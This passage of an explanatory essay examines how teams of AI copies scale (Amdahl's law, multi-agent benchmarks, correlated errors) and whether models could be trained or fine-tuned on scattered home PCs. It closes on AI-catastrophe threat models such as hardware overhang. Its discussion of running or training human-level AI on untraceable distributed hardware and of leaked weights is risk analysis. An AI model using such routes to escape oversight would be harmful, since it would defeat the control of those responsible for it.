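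Running more copies is a direct way to build a collective, and the group can finish a job sooner if the job divides into parts. But each copy is no cleverer than before. Bostrom expected collectives to do best on problems that break up easily, and thought a quality superintelligence might solve some problems that no collective could. He also thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A collective good enough at AI research could therefore gain quality indirectly, by designing a better AI.

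### What the sequential part costs

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply the law named after him to teams of AI agents:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that the team can divide and *n* is the number of copies. Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are steps that each need the result of the one before. A hundred copies can do the other 90 hours of work in 54 minutes, but those steps still take 10 hours, so no number of copies can speed the job up more than tenfold.

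John Gustafson, a computer scientist, replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. The sequential part often stays about the same size while the divisible part grows. His group had achieved speedups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors by enlarging the problems. In the example, 100 copies working for the full 100 hours could complete the 10 hours of sequential work and 9,000 hours of divisible work, about 90 times as much as a single copy could do in that time.

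| Copies | Time for the original job | Work done in 100 hours, compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 19 hours | 9.1 |
| 100 | 10.9 hours | 90 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 hours | 900 |

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are both right, because Amdahl's gives the time to finish a fixed job and Gustafson's gives the amount of work a group can do in a fixed time. A thousand copies could check a thousand drug candidates about as quickly as one copy checks one, but they couldn't finish one long derivation a thousand times faster. Waiting also counts as sequential time. If cells take three weeks to grow, extra copies can run other experiments meanwhile, but they can't make the cells grow faster.

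Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents, all running the same model. Each team had a set of 20 small programming tasks. In some sets, 18 tasks were independent, and in others, 16 depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. The teams gained most on independent tasks and almost nothing on dependent ones, as the law predicts.

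When the agents had to divide the tasks among themselves, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of one agent. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's work, and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, agents that chose their own tasks could take over work from a slow teammate.

How much of a job can be split among agents depends partly on how the job is set up. Carlini's 16 agents were writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. At first, hundreds of separate tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system's kernel, which was one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

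Carlini got the team of agents making progress again by using GCC, an existing compiler known to work. In each trial, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and the new compiler handled a random selection of the rest. If the kernel failed to run, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs in different files. The team finished a compiler of 100,000 lines at a cost of just under $20,000. But a person came up with the solution, and it relied on comparison with a working compiler. No working version exists to compare against when the task is to make something entirely new.

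### Many attempts at one problem

Copies don't have to cooperate to be useful. Each can attempt the whole problem separately, and one success may be enough.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how much this helps. They gave an open-weight DeepSeek model bugs from real software projects and checked its fixes with the projects' own tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

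The gain was much smaller than it would have been if all the faults had been equally hard. With a 15.9% chance of success at each attempt, ten attempts would then have fixed 82% of them. Even 250 attempts left 44% unfixed, so the model must have had almost no chance on many of them. More copies help only with problems that one copy would solve occasionally. On a set of programming-contest problems, for example, 10,000 attempts raised the success rate of a small Google model from 0.02% to 7.1%, but Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of them in 10,000 attempts.

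The method also depends on recognising a correct answer. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model mathematics problems that no program checked automatically. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one answer was right 82.9% of the time, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.4%. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the candidates, the largest gain in accuracy from the extra attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

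Checking is easiest in programming and formal mathematics, so many weak copies can best replace a strong one in those fields. The home model in the earlier illustration gets each step right 98% of the time, so it completes 36% of 50-step jobs correctly. If five PCs each tried the job independently, at least one would succeed 89% of the time, and a reliable test could pick out a success. Without such a test, the owner couldn't tell which of the five results, if any, were correct.

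### Dividing the work among agents

The evidence is more mixed when agents share a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget, so a single agent could reason for longer than each member of a team.

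On financial analysis, teams with a lead agent scored 80.8% higher than single agents, with an average success rate of 63% instead of 35%. One agent could study a company's regulatory filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. On a planning task in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents. One agent might make an item in three steps, by looking up the recipe, arranging the materials and crafting it. A team split this into three jobs for separate agents, though two of the jobs were unnecessary, and used up its budget on messages.

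Across all six benchmarks, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. Adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. On repairs to real software, for instance, single agents succeeded 52% of the time and teams between 44% and 51%. The models date from 2025 and the teams were small, so the results may not apply to the much larger teams of late 2026.

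Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports a larger gain, but the systems it compared did not have equal budgets. A lead agent with several helpers outscored a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test of research questions. One question asked for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The lead agent and its helpers could look up many companies at once, while the single agent worked through them slowly and failed.

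Anthropic found that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of a team's advantage may therefore come from more total thinking, which a single agent could also do if it had longer. Switching to a newer model improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

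In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive who could hire up to eight specialists. All ran on the same parameters and differed only in their instructions and in what they had read. On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, the full organisation scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for the model working alone.

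A single agent that used as many tokens as the organisation of nine copies achieved about four-fifths of the organisation's average gain across 12 benchmarks, so only a small part of the improvement came from having several agents instead of one that thinks for longer. The organisation's main advantage was speed, as it finished in about a third of the time.

The training mattered too. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organisation, each did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it did alone, so copies don't automatically work well as a team. The study is also some of the best evidence about machines close to a home PC, because the Avalon model uses only 12 billion of its parameters per token. At four bits per parameter, the model would take up about 60 GB, which is too much for one gaming card but would fit in a PC with 128 GB of ordinary memory.

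### Teams of a thousand

In the second half of 2026, researchers began to test much larger groups. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access. No agent was in charge. Each one announced which part it would work on, shared what it learned, and merged its finished code with the other agents' code.

A single agent's version of pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, passed 33.9% of the tests. A team of 128 agents reached 50.9%, and a team of 1,024 reached 55.1%. Up to 128 agents, each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points on average. The last three doublings brought in 896 more agents but added only about 1.4 points each.

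Larger teams were also faster in the early stages. The pandoc project had passed 30% of the tests within half an hour with 128 agents, but took an hour and a half with 8, so 16 times as many agents made it about three times as fast.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, produced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. Andrew Wiles first proved the theorem in 1995, but a computer-checkable version of his proof was a long-standing goal. The team took 28.7 hours. In September, dozens of agents and a human researcher had taken 11 days to produce the first such proof.

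The second team was about nine times as fast, partly because it was larger, but it also used a newer model. It started with 47 results from the September proof and a list of 59 intermediate goals, so much of the hard work of dividing the problem was already done. The agents also had an automatic checker that rejected any wrong step an agent tried to pass on to the others.

The run used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the September project. That is 19,000 tokens a second for the whole team, or 19 for each agent. A thousand home PCs would have enough network capacity to work this way. Even if every machine received everything the others wrote, each would need only about 0.6 Mbit/s. The PCs would also be fast enough, since an RTX 3090 running Qwen4-35B-A3B generates more than six times as many tokens a second as one of these agents did. But the model on each PC would be much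 weaker than Fable 5.2.

A machine can receive far more text than its AI can read. On Bartlett's RTX 3090, a 27-billion-parameter model read 35 times as fast as it wrote, so a copy that wrote nothing could follow the complete output of at most 35 others. The whole Fermat team's output would fill a context of 262,144 tokens in 14 seconds. Members of a large team therefore have to ignore almost everything their teammates write.

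The Fermat agents managed this with a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. In Anthropic's September project, the first attempts had failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in smaller teams where every agent kept talking to every other, performance rose at first as agents joined, then fell. In tests of logical reasoning, going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of one Llama model by 27%. The amount of discussion in such teams grows roughly with the square of their size, since ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500.

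The largest team so far worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that nobody had solved. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced the final proof. So a very large team of copies can do original mathematics, but this doesn't show whether the proof needed 10,000 agents or whether 100 would have found it a few weeks later.

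*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that extra agents add a lot of speed but much less intelligence, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much this matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily. The Avalon and pandoc results both support Naam's view of small and medium-sized gains. Neither tested whether a large team can come up with a new idea that a single copy would never have, which Naam treats as the harder question.

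### Duplicated effort

Economists ran into the same problem with human researchers. If twice as many people work on a subject, some of them will make the same discovery at about the same time, and the second discovery adds nothing. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put this into a model of economic growth, which in simplified form is:

rate of new ideas = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent λ measures how much researchers get in each other's way, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1.

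If λ is 0.5, then 10,000 copies of an AI produce ideas only 100 times as fast as one copy, because 10,000^0.5 = 100. Making each AI faster avoids this loss, at least when the work doesn't have to wait for experiments. A thousand copies at human speed would do the work of about 32 researchers, while a hundred copies at ten times human speed would do the work of 100, although both groups do the same amount of thinking. Under this assumption, one data centre running fast copies would produce ideas faster than a swarm of slow home PCs doing the same total amount of thinking.

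Nobody knows the right value of λ for AI copies. In the pandoc experiment, 16 times as many agents reached the 30% mark three times as fast, which would make λ about 0.4. That estimate is very rough, because it covers one program, with progress measured only every half-hour, and some of the shortfall from a 16-fold speedup must have come from sequential work rather than duplication. Naam points to a similar gap inside OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

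Good organisation can prevent some duplication. When Anthropic's lead agent gave its helpers vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, two of them did the same research on 2025 supply chains. Clearer task descriptions reduced the problem. In Carlini's team, an agent claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name, so a second agent had to choose another. This works when the tasks are already known, but researchers can't claim a new idea before they have it, and copies of the same AI are especially likely to think of the same one first.

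### Identical copies make the same mistakes

A majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 always give the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as one person.

Copies of an AI fall somewhere in between. They have the same parameters, so they know the same facts and share the same misconceptions. They can still give different answers, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random, and because each copy may have read different material. A standard formula from statistics estimates how many independent voters a group is worth when its members' errors are correlated:

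effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between two members' errors. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 independent voters, and a thousand are worth just under five, which is the limit for a group of any size. If different people had a correlation of 0.02, a thousand of them would be worth about 48. These correlations are only examples, and people who have all read the same textbook may do no better than copies.

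The plateau that Brown and colleagues found looks like this effect. As the number of votes grows, the winner settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more votes make the wrong result more certain. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes running a small trial to estimate how many agents in a team provide independent evidence. In some teams that number keeps growing as agents join, while in others it never passes a fixed limit. The title refers to Max Ringelmann, an engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them are pulling.

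Letting copies talk before they vote may make them even less independent. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options. The agents drifted towards the same choice, even though there was no right answer and no reward for agreeing. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models tend to be agreeable, which can suppress useful disagreement.

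Copies can still find each other's mistakes, because it is often easier to see that an answer is wrong than to produce the right one. In one of the 32-agent runs that Zhan and colleagues describe, several agents had approved a piece of code when another found a case where it failed. Those agents withdrew their approval, and the code's author fixed the fault. A mistake that comes from something the model never learned is harder to catch, because every copy has the same gap. Mixing different models helps, as does an outside check such as a test or an experiment.

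### What copies have that people don't

A team of copies can be easier to expand than a team of people. An organisation that needs another expert has to find, hire and train one, and Frederick Brooks, a software engineer, warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A new copy of Qwen 3.8 27B is a 17 GB download, which takes about 23 minutes at 100 Mbit/s and isn't needed if the file is already on the machine. The chief executive in the Avalon experiments could hire and fire specialists during a task.

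A new copy has the same general knowledge as the others but doesn't know the project. Carlini's agents each started with an empty context and spent considerable time getting oriented, so he told them to keep detailed notes for their successors. Still, catching up takes minutes rather than months. A full context for Qwen 3.8 27B is only about 1 MB of text, which an RTX 3090 could process in a little over three minutes at the speed Bartlett measured on a short prompt.

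*we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, an essay about how many AIs existing hardware could run, describes two more advantages of identical parameters. If further training teaches one copy a new skill, the others can receive the same update, whereas people can't copy skills to each other. Each copy can also understand what the others write.

A commenter on the essay doubted both points. Training a model on one task slightly damages its performance on others, so a million copies that had each learned something different probably couldn't be merged into one model with all of their skills. The commenter also said that some mornings they couldn't understand code they had written the night before, so being the same mind doesn't guarantee understanding. Even if the first objection is right, one copy could learn something and then replace all the others, so the whole team could improve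 together as long as the copies learned one after another and not separately.

Copying matters most if the original is exceptional. Human organisations have to fill most of their posts with people less able than their best member, and nobody could hire a second John von Neumann. If an AI met Byrnes's standard and ran on one gaming PC, anyone with ten thousand such machines could run ten thousand copies, each as able as von Neumann. With λ at 0.5, they would produce ideas only a hundred times as fast as one copy. They would also all have the same blind spots.

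## Could an AI be trained on scattered machines?

An AI has to be trained before it can be copied. Home PCs can run a model split between them because each PC passes on only a short list of numbers per token, but training requires them to exchange far more data.

In the ordinary method, each machine, or group of closely connected machines, holds a complete copy of the model and works through its own share of the training text. After each batch, it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's errors. The machines average their gradients, make the same change to every copy, and start the next batch. Each gradient is the size of the model, so every machine has to send and receive that much data for every batch.

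With 10 billion parameters and 32 bits per number, a gradient comes to 320 billion bits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 Mbit/s. Sending one gradient then takes:

320,000 Mbit ÷ 60 Mbit/s ≈ 5,300 seconds, or 89 minutes

The machine still has to download the average. By contrast, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a data centre would take 0.8 seconds to compute one step for a model of this size. For DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, each exchange over home connections would take eight days. The model needed about 235,000 steps, so Epoch AI estimates that training it with an exchange at every step would take 5,000 years.

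Training also takes several times as much memory as running a model. For each parameter, a machine has to store the parameter itself, its gradient and, with the usual method, two running averages. At 32 bits each, these four numbers take 16 bytes, so a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 GB, the combined memory of five RTX 5090s.

### Many local steps, one shared correction

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange data much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method with two levels of training, whose name is short for "Distributed Low-Communication":

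1. Every worker, which may be one machine or a closely connected group, starts with the same model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own text for several hundred ordinary steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the workers average these differences.
4. The average becomes a single correction to the shared model. The correction has momentum, meaning that it also continues partly in the direction of earlier corrections.
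5. Every worker receives the corrected model and begins again.

If the workers train alone for 500 steps between uploads, they communicate 500 times less than in ordinary training. The 89-minute upload then averages about 11 seconds per step.

Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training with the same amount of text and computation. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But increasing the number of workers from eight to 64 lowered perplexity only to 14.96, even though the 64 workers processed eight times as much text.

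Charles and colleagues then checked whether the method still works for larger models. They kept the total amount of text fixed and compared loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. With eight workers, loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. A 10-billion-parameter model trained by two workers had 0.2% lower loss than one trained in the ordinary way. Infrequent communication therefore harms large models less than small ones.

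The number of workers is a bigger problem. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports tests with up to 128 workers, using models of a few hundred million parameters. At 128 workers, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% higher than that of ordinary training, and an improved version's was 9.7% higher. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) argues that this happens partly because each worker sees a smaller share of each batch when there are many workers, which makes that worker's estimates less reliable.

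Making up for these percentages takes a lot of computation. In the trend that Charles and colleagues measured, doubling both the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on takes four times the computation and lowers the loss by only 6.4%. At that rate, making up for a loss 16.5% too high takes roughly 25 times the computation, and 9.7% takes about seven times. Epoch AI had extrapolated from one to eight workers and estimated that 10,000 workers would need only six times the computation of ordinary training. That now looks optimistic, unless the penalty shrinks a great deal in larger models.

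### The largest runs

Several groups have trained language models over the internet. The next table lists some of the largest runs. Its computation figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are based on six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 servers, with 112 H100s in all |
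| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved participants, each holding the whole model |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 60 contributors' cards at a time, plus the company's own |

The company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, which used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes, then synchronising took another eight. Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network with a different method, which sends the most important changes first.

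Covenant-72B appears to be the largest scattered run of 2026 by computation. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined 30 local steps with heavy compression. Each participant sent only one in 64 of the numbers in its update, at two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later updates. Each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of training, with uploads limited to 110 Mbit/s. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point. A checking program tested whether each participant's update improved the model, to stop anyone earning rewards by submitting junk.

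Lidin and colleagues also compared the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly more than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and the version of Consilience they tested scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Scattered training can therefore produce a respectable model, but about two years behind the best.

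None of the first three runs in the table used home gaming PCs. Joining Covenant-72B required eight B200s, which are data-centre GPUs, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* estimates that renting them cost about $50 an hour. INTELLECT-1 ran on servers with eight H100s each. Consilience's parameters alone would take up 80 GB at 16 bits, far more than a gaming card holds. These runs are evidence that a few dozen owners of powerful servers can train a model together over the internet, which is a much weaker result than training one on thousands of home computers.

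Macrocosmos, another company, has since trained a model with 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls this the largest such run ever announced. The company 0G also claims a training system that can handle 107 billion parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much training a model received. Macrocosmos used 48 A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, in five American data centres. Even at full rated speed, those would need about a year to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

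### Training on gaming cards

The training run that came closest to using home PCs was Pluralis-8B, which lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) avoided the memory problem by dividing the model into seven groups of layers. Each machine held one group, as when a model is divided for inference, and several machines held copies of the same group.

The designers had to reduce both kinds of traffic. Without compression, the numbers passed from one group of layers to the next would total 671 Mbit for a 4,096-token piece of text and take more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s. The designers restricted the model so that a list of numbers a hundredth as long carries the same information. To keep the copies of each group similar, the machines averaged a random 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while training continued. Parameters change slowly,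 so a slightly outdated average still works, whereas an outdated gradient would be much less useful.

The system worked well despite unreliable volunteers, maintaining about 170,000 tokens a second while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of rated computing power, it was 63% as productive as a cluster of H100s. Its loss stayed only slightly above that of a data-centre run whose model had the same compression built in. The comparison therefore shows that spreading the training across scattered machines did little harm, but not whether the compression did any.

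Of the 330 contributing machines, 55% had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, and most of the others had workstation cards. Even so, many were probably not home PCs. The organisers required at least 80 GB of ordinary memory, which rules out many gaming computers. The median machine had 504 GB, about twice what most desktop motherboards accept, so some of the gaming cards were apparently in servers. Pluralis supplied 44 machines, including all those that held the model's first and last layers. In an earlier run, the company had trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet with more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs.

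Adding machines doesn't always mean more progress, even with a design made for them. Volunteers asked to join the run from 612 different internet addresses, and 404 of those never got in. The organisers also decided against adding machines to the slowest group of layers, because extra copies were more likely to drift apart.

### How far could scattered training grow?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth probably wouldn't prevent much larger scattered runs, because developers could still combine many ways of reducing traffic. It thought gathering enough hardware would be harder. The largest scattered runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in scattered runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, scattered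 training would catch up in about five and a half years.

To judge whether such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at the largest networks people have formed for other purposes. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about enough to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network contains roughly $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could supply 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks scattered networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but doubts they will catch up this decade.

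Growth seems to have slowed since then. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much computation as the Consilience version in the table, so the 20-fold trend has not continued unless somebody has completed a much larger run since March. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open project with a conventional training run planned to last about three months from August. That run would use about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. So scattered training is not yet the best way for outsiders to build a large model.

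The frontier may be a little closer than Grok 4 suggests. Most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 200 times the computation used for Covenant-72B. Home PCs could in principle supply that much. Pluralis-8B did about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on roughly 100 machines, so reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 130,000 of them. Byrnes had seen the same number of RTX 4090 sales reported in early 2023. Together, the machines would need nearly five times the computing power of Folding@home at its peak. The estimate also holds only if 130,000 machines would work as efficiently as 100, which the tests with many DiLoCo workers make doubtful.

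Large companies can scatter their training far more easily. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, linked by connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The model did as well on benchmarks as one trained conventionally. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible run using 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Sites like these are easy to find, unlike 130,000 home computers.

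### If an AI learned as people do

All these estimates assume that an AI has to learn the way today's language models do. People need much less training. Measured against the computation of a year's work, Byrnes estimates that training a person takes about 20 times as much, while Karnofsky estimates that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much.

The difference determines who could train a human-level AI. If a brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper bound, it does about 6 × 10²² FLOP in 20 years, about as much as it took to train INTELLECT-1. One RTX 4090 could do that in two years at low precision if its arithmetic units stayed busy. With Karnofsky's ratio, training the same AI would take around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 10,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP in the Claude comparison.

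Current models fall between the two. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hessling's RTX 5090 ran a model of that size at 52 tokens a second. Running nonstop at that speed for a year would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so training the model takes as much computation as running one copy for about 18,000 years.

*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a person learns from about 200 million tokens of text, a fifty-thousandth of the 10 trillion in the example. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* concludes that if researchers could reproduce that kind of learning, and a gaming PC were enough to run the result, people could also train a human-level AI from scratch on hardware that nobody could trace. They would not need a scattered network to do it.

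The AI researcher Carl Shulman has offered an evolutionary explanation for why people train so briefly. A common rule for language models, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a network as big as the brain would need millions of years of learning. No early human could live that long, so evolution produced a large brain that learns for a couple of decades. On this view, people have a low ratio of training computation to running computation because their lives are short, not because they have an especially good way of learning.

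Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He thinks the brain's memory is far too small for the explanation to work. The explanation also fits poorly with evidence that people's skills level off. A brain with millions of years of useful learning ahead of it should keep improving, though other changes with age make this evidence harder to interpret. The cortex also probably learns so differently from a language model that a rule for one may not apply to the other.

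If Shulman is right, the low ratio weakens the home-PC claim. An AI could learn briefly, as humans do, but only with an enormous network, which would take a lot of computing power to run and would not fit on a gaming card. Vegesna and colleagues give some support to this. They found that when the amount of text is fixed, the best model size keeps growing as more computation becomes available. Extrapolating to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, they recommend about 7,000 times as many parameters as the usual rule does.

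Even on Byrnes's account, the machine that runs an AI may be too small to train it. If most of the brain's storage is needed mainly for learning, as he suggests, 100 GB of knowledge might come from a 100 TB network, in which case only someone with thousands of GPUs could do the original training. Even with a low ratio of computation, training at home is possible only if learning also needs little memory.

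### Adjusting a model that already exists

People who want their own AI can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means briefly continuing its training on text they choose, rather than train one from scratch. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot by training it on 14.8 billion more tokens, about 1.3% of the number used in its original training.

Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computation than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, about 75 books, needs roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or five hours at the average speed of a machine in the Pluralis run. Training every parameter would need more memory than a gaming card has, but a common method called LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If the original parameters are stored at four bits each, the job can fit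 on one card.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, is also easier to spread across scattered machines than the original training. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is ordinary inference. The machines that do it only have to send back text, and they can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 (2025) used more than 800 machines in this way to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating the attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the model. A four-bit copy of a model that size fits on an RTX 5090, so gaming PCs could do this kind of work if someone else had already trained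 the starting model.

Byrnes therefore suspects that the ratio of training compute to running compute may not matter much in practice. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train a human-level AI from scratch, he expects its parameters to leak eventually, and fine-tuning it could be about as dangerous as training a new one. This argument depends on the parameters leaking or on a company publishing them, as Alibaba and DeepSeek do with their current models. Until then, people with home PCs can fine-tune only the weaker models that are already public.

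## What do the answers change in accounts of AI catastrophe?

In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. The second estimate assumes no major disruption to the chip industry, such as the bombing of factories in Taiwan.

He kept both estimates in June 2024, when he raised his memory limit from 10 GB to 100 GB. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that one gaming card would be enough even to train such an AI from scratch. His guess is about a future type of AI that learns more like the brain does, not about language models, which he thinks will never meet his standard.

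Byrnes also listed ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more: a missed principle of intelligence, a memory requirement of 10–100 TB, "unknown unknowns", and the chance that people will settle on a needlessly complicated algorithm. Something like this last case happened with attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones. Researchers at first combined it with many other components, and a team showed only in 2017 that the model worked without them. Byrnes gives little weight to the chance of a needlessly complicated algorithm because he thinks somebody would find and remove the useless parts within three years.

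The main forecast against Byrnes's estimate is the Metaculus median, which has fallen by a factor of three since he wrote, from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 9.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but is still about a thousand times his upper bound of 10¹⁴. The forecasters have not come closer to agreeing with one another. When the median was 1.1 × 10¹⁷, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 3.6 × 10¹⁴ to 3.1 × 10¹⁹, a slightly wider range than when the median was 1.6 × 10¹⁷.

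The median is weak evidence against Byrnes. He found only one person in the comments who gave a specific argument for such high numbers, and it was Aguirre's argument from Landauer's limit. The question also stays open until 2075, so forecasters may not learn for decades whether they were right. Still, a thousandfold disagreement could change most of the consequences, so it makes sense to work through them with both a low requirement of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a high one of 10¹⁷.

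### How many copies could existing chips run?

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AIs already exists when someone develops the software. A great many such AIs would then probably exist soon after the first.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) makes the classic argument about this. It starts from a prediction by Moravec and others that computers as powerful as the brain would become cheap and lead to human-level software within about two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

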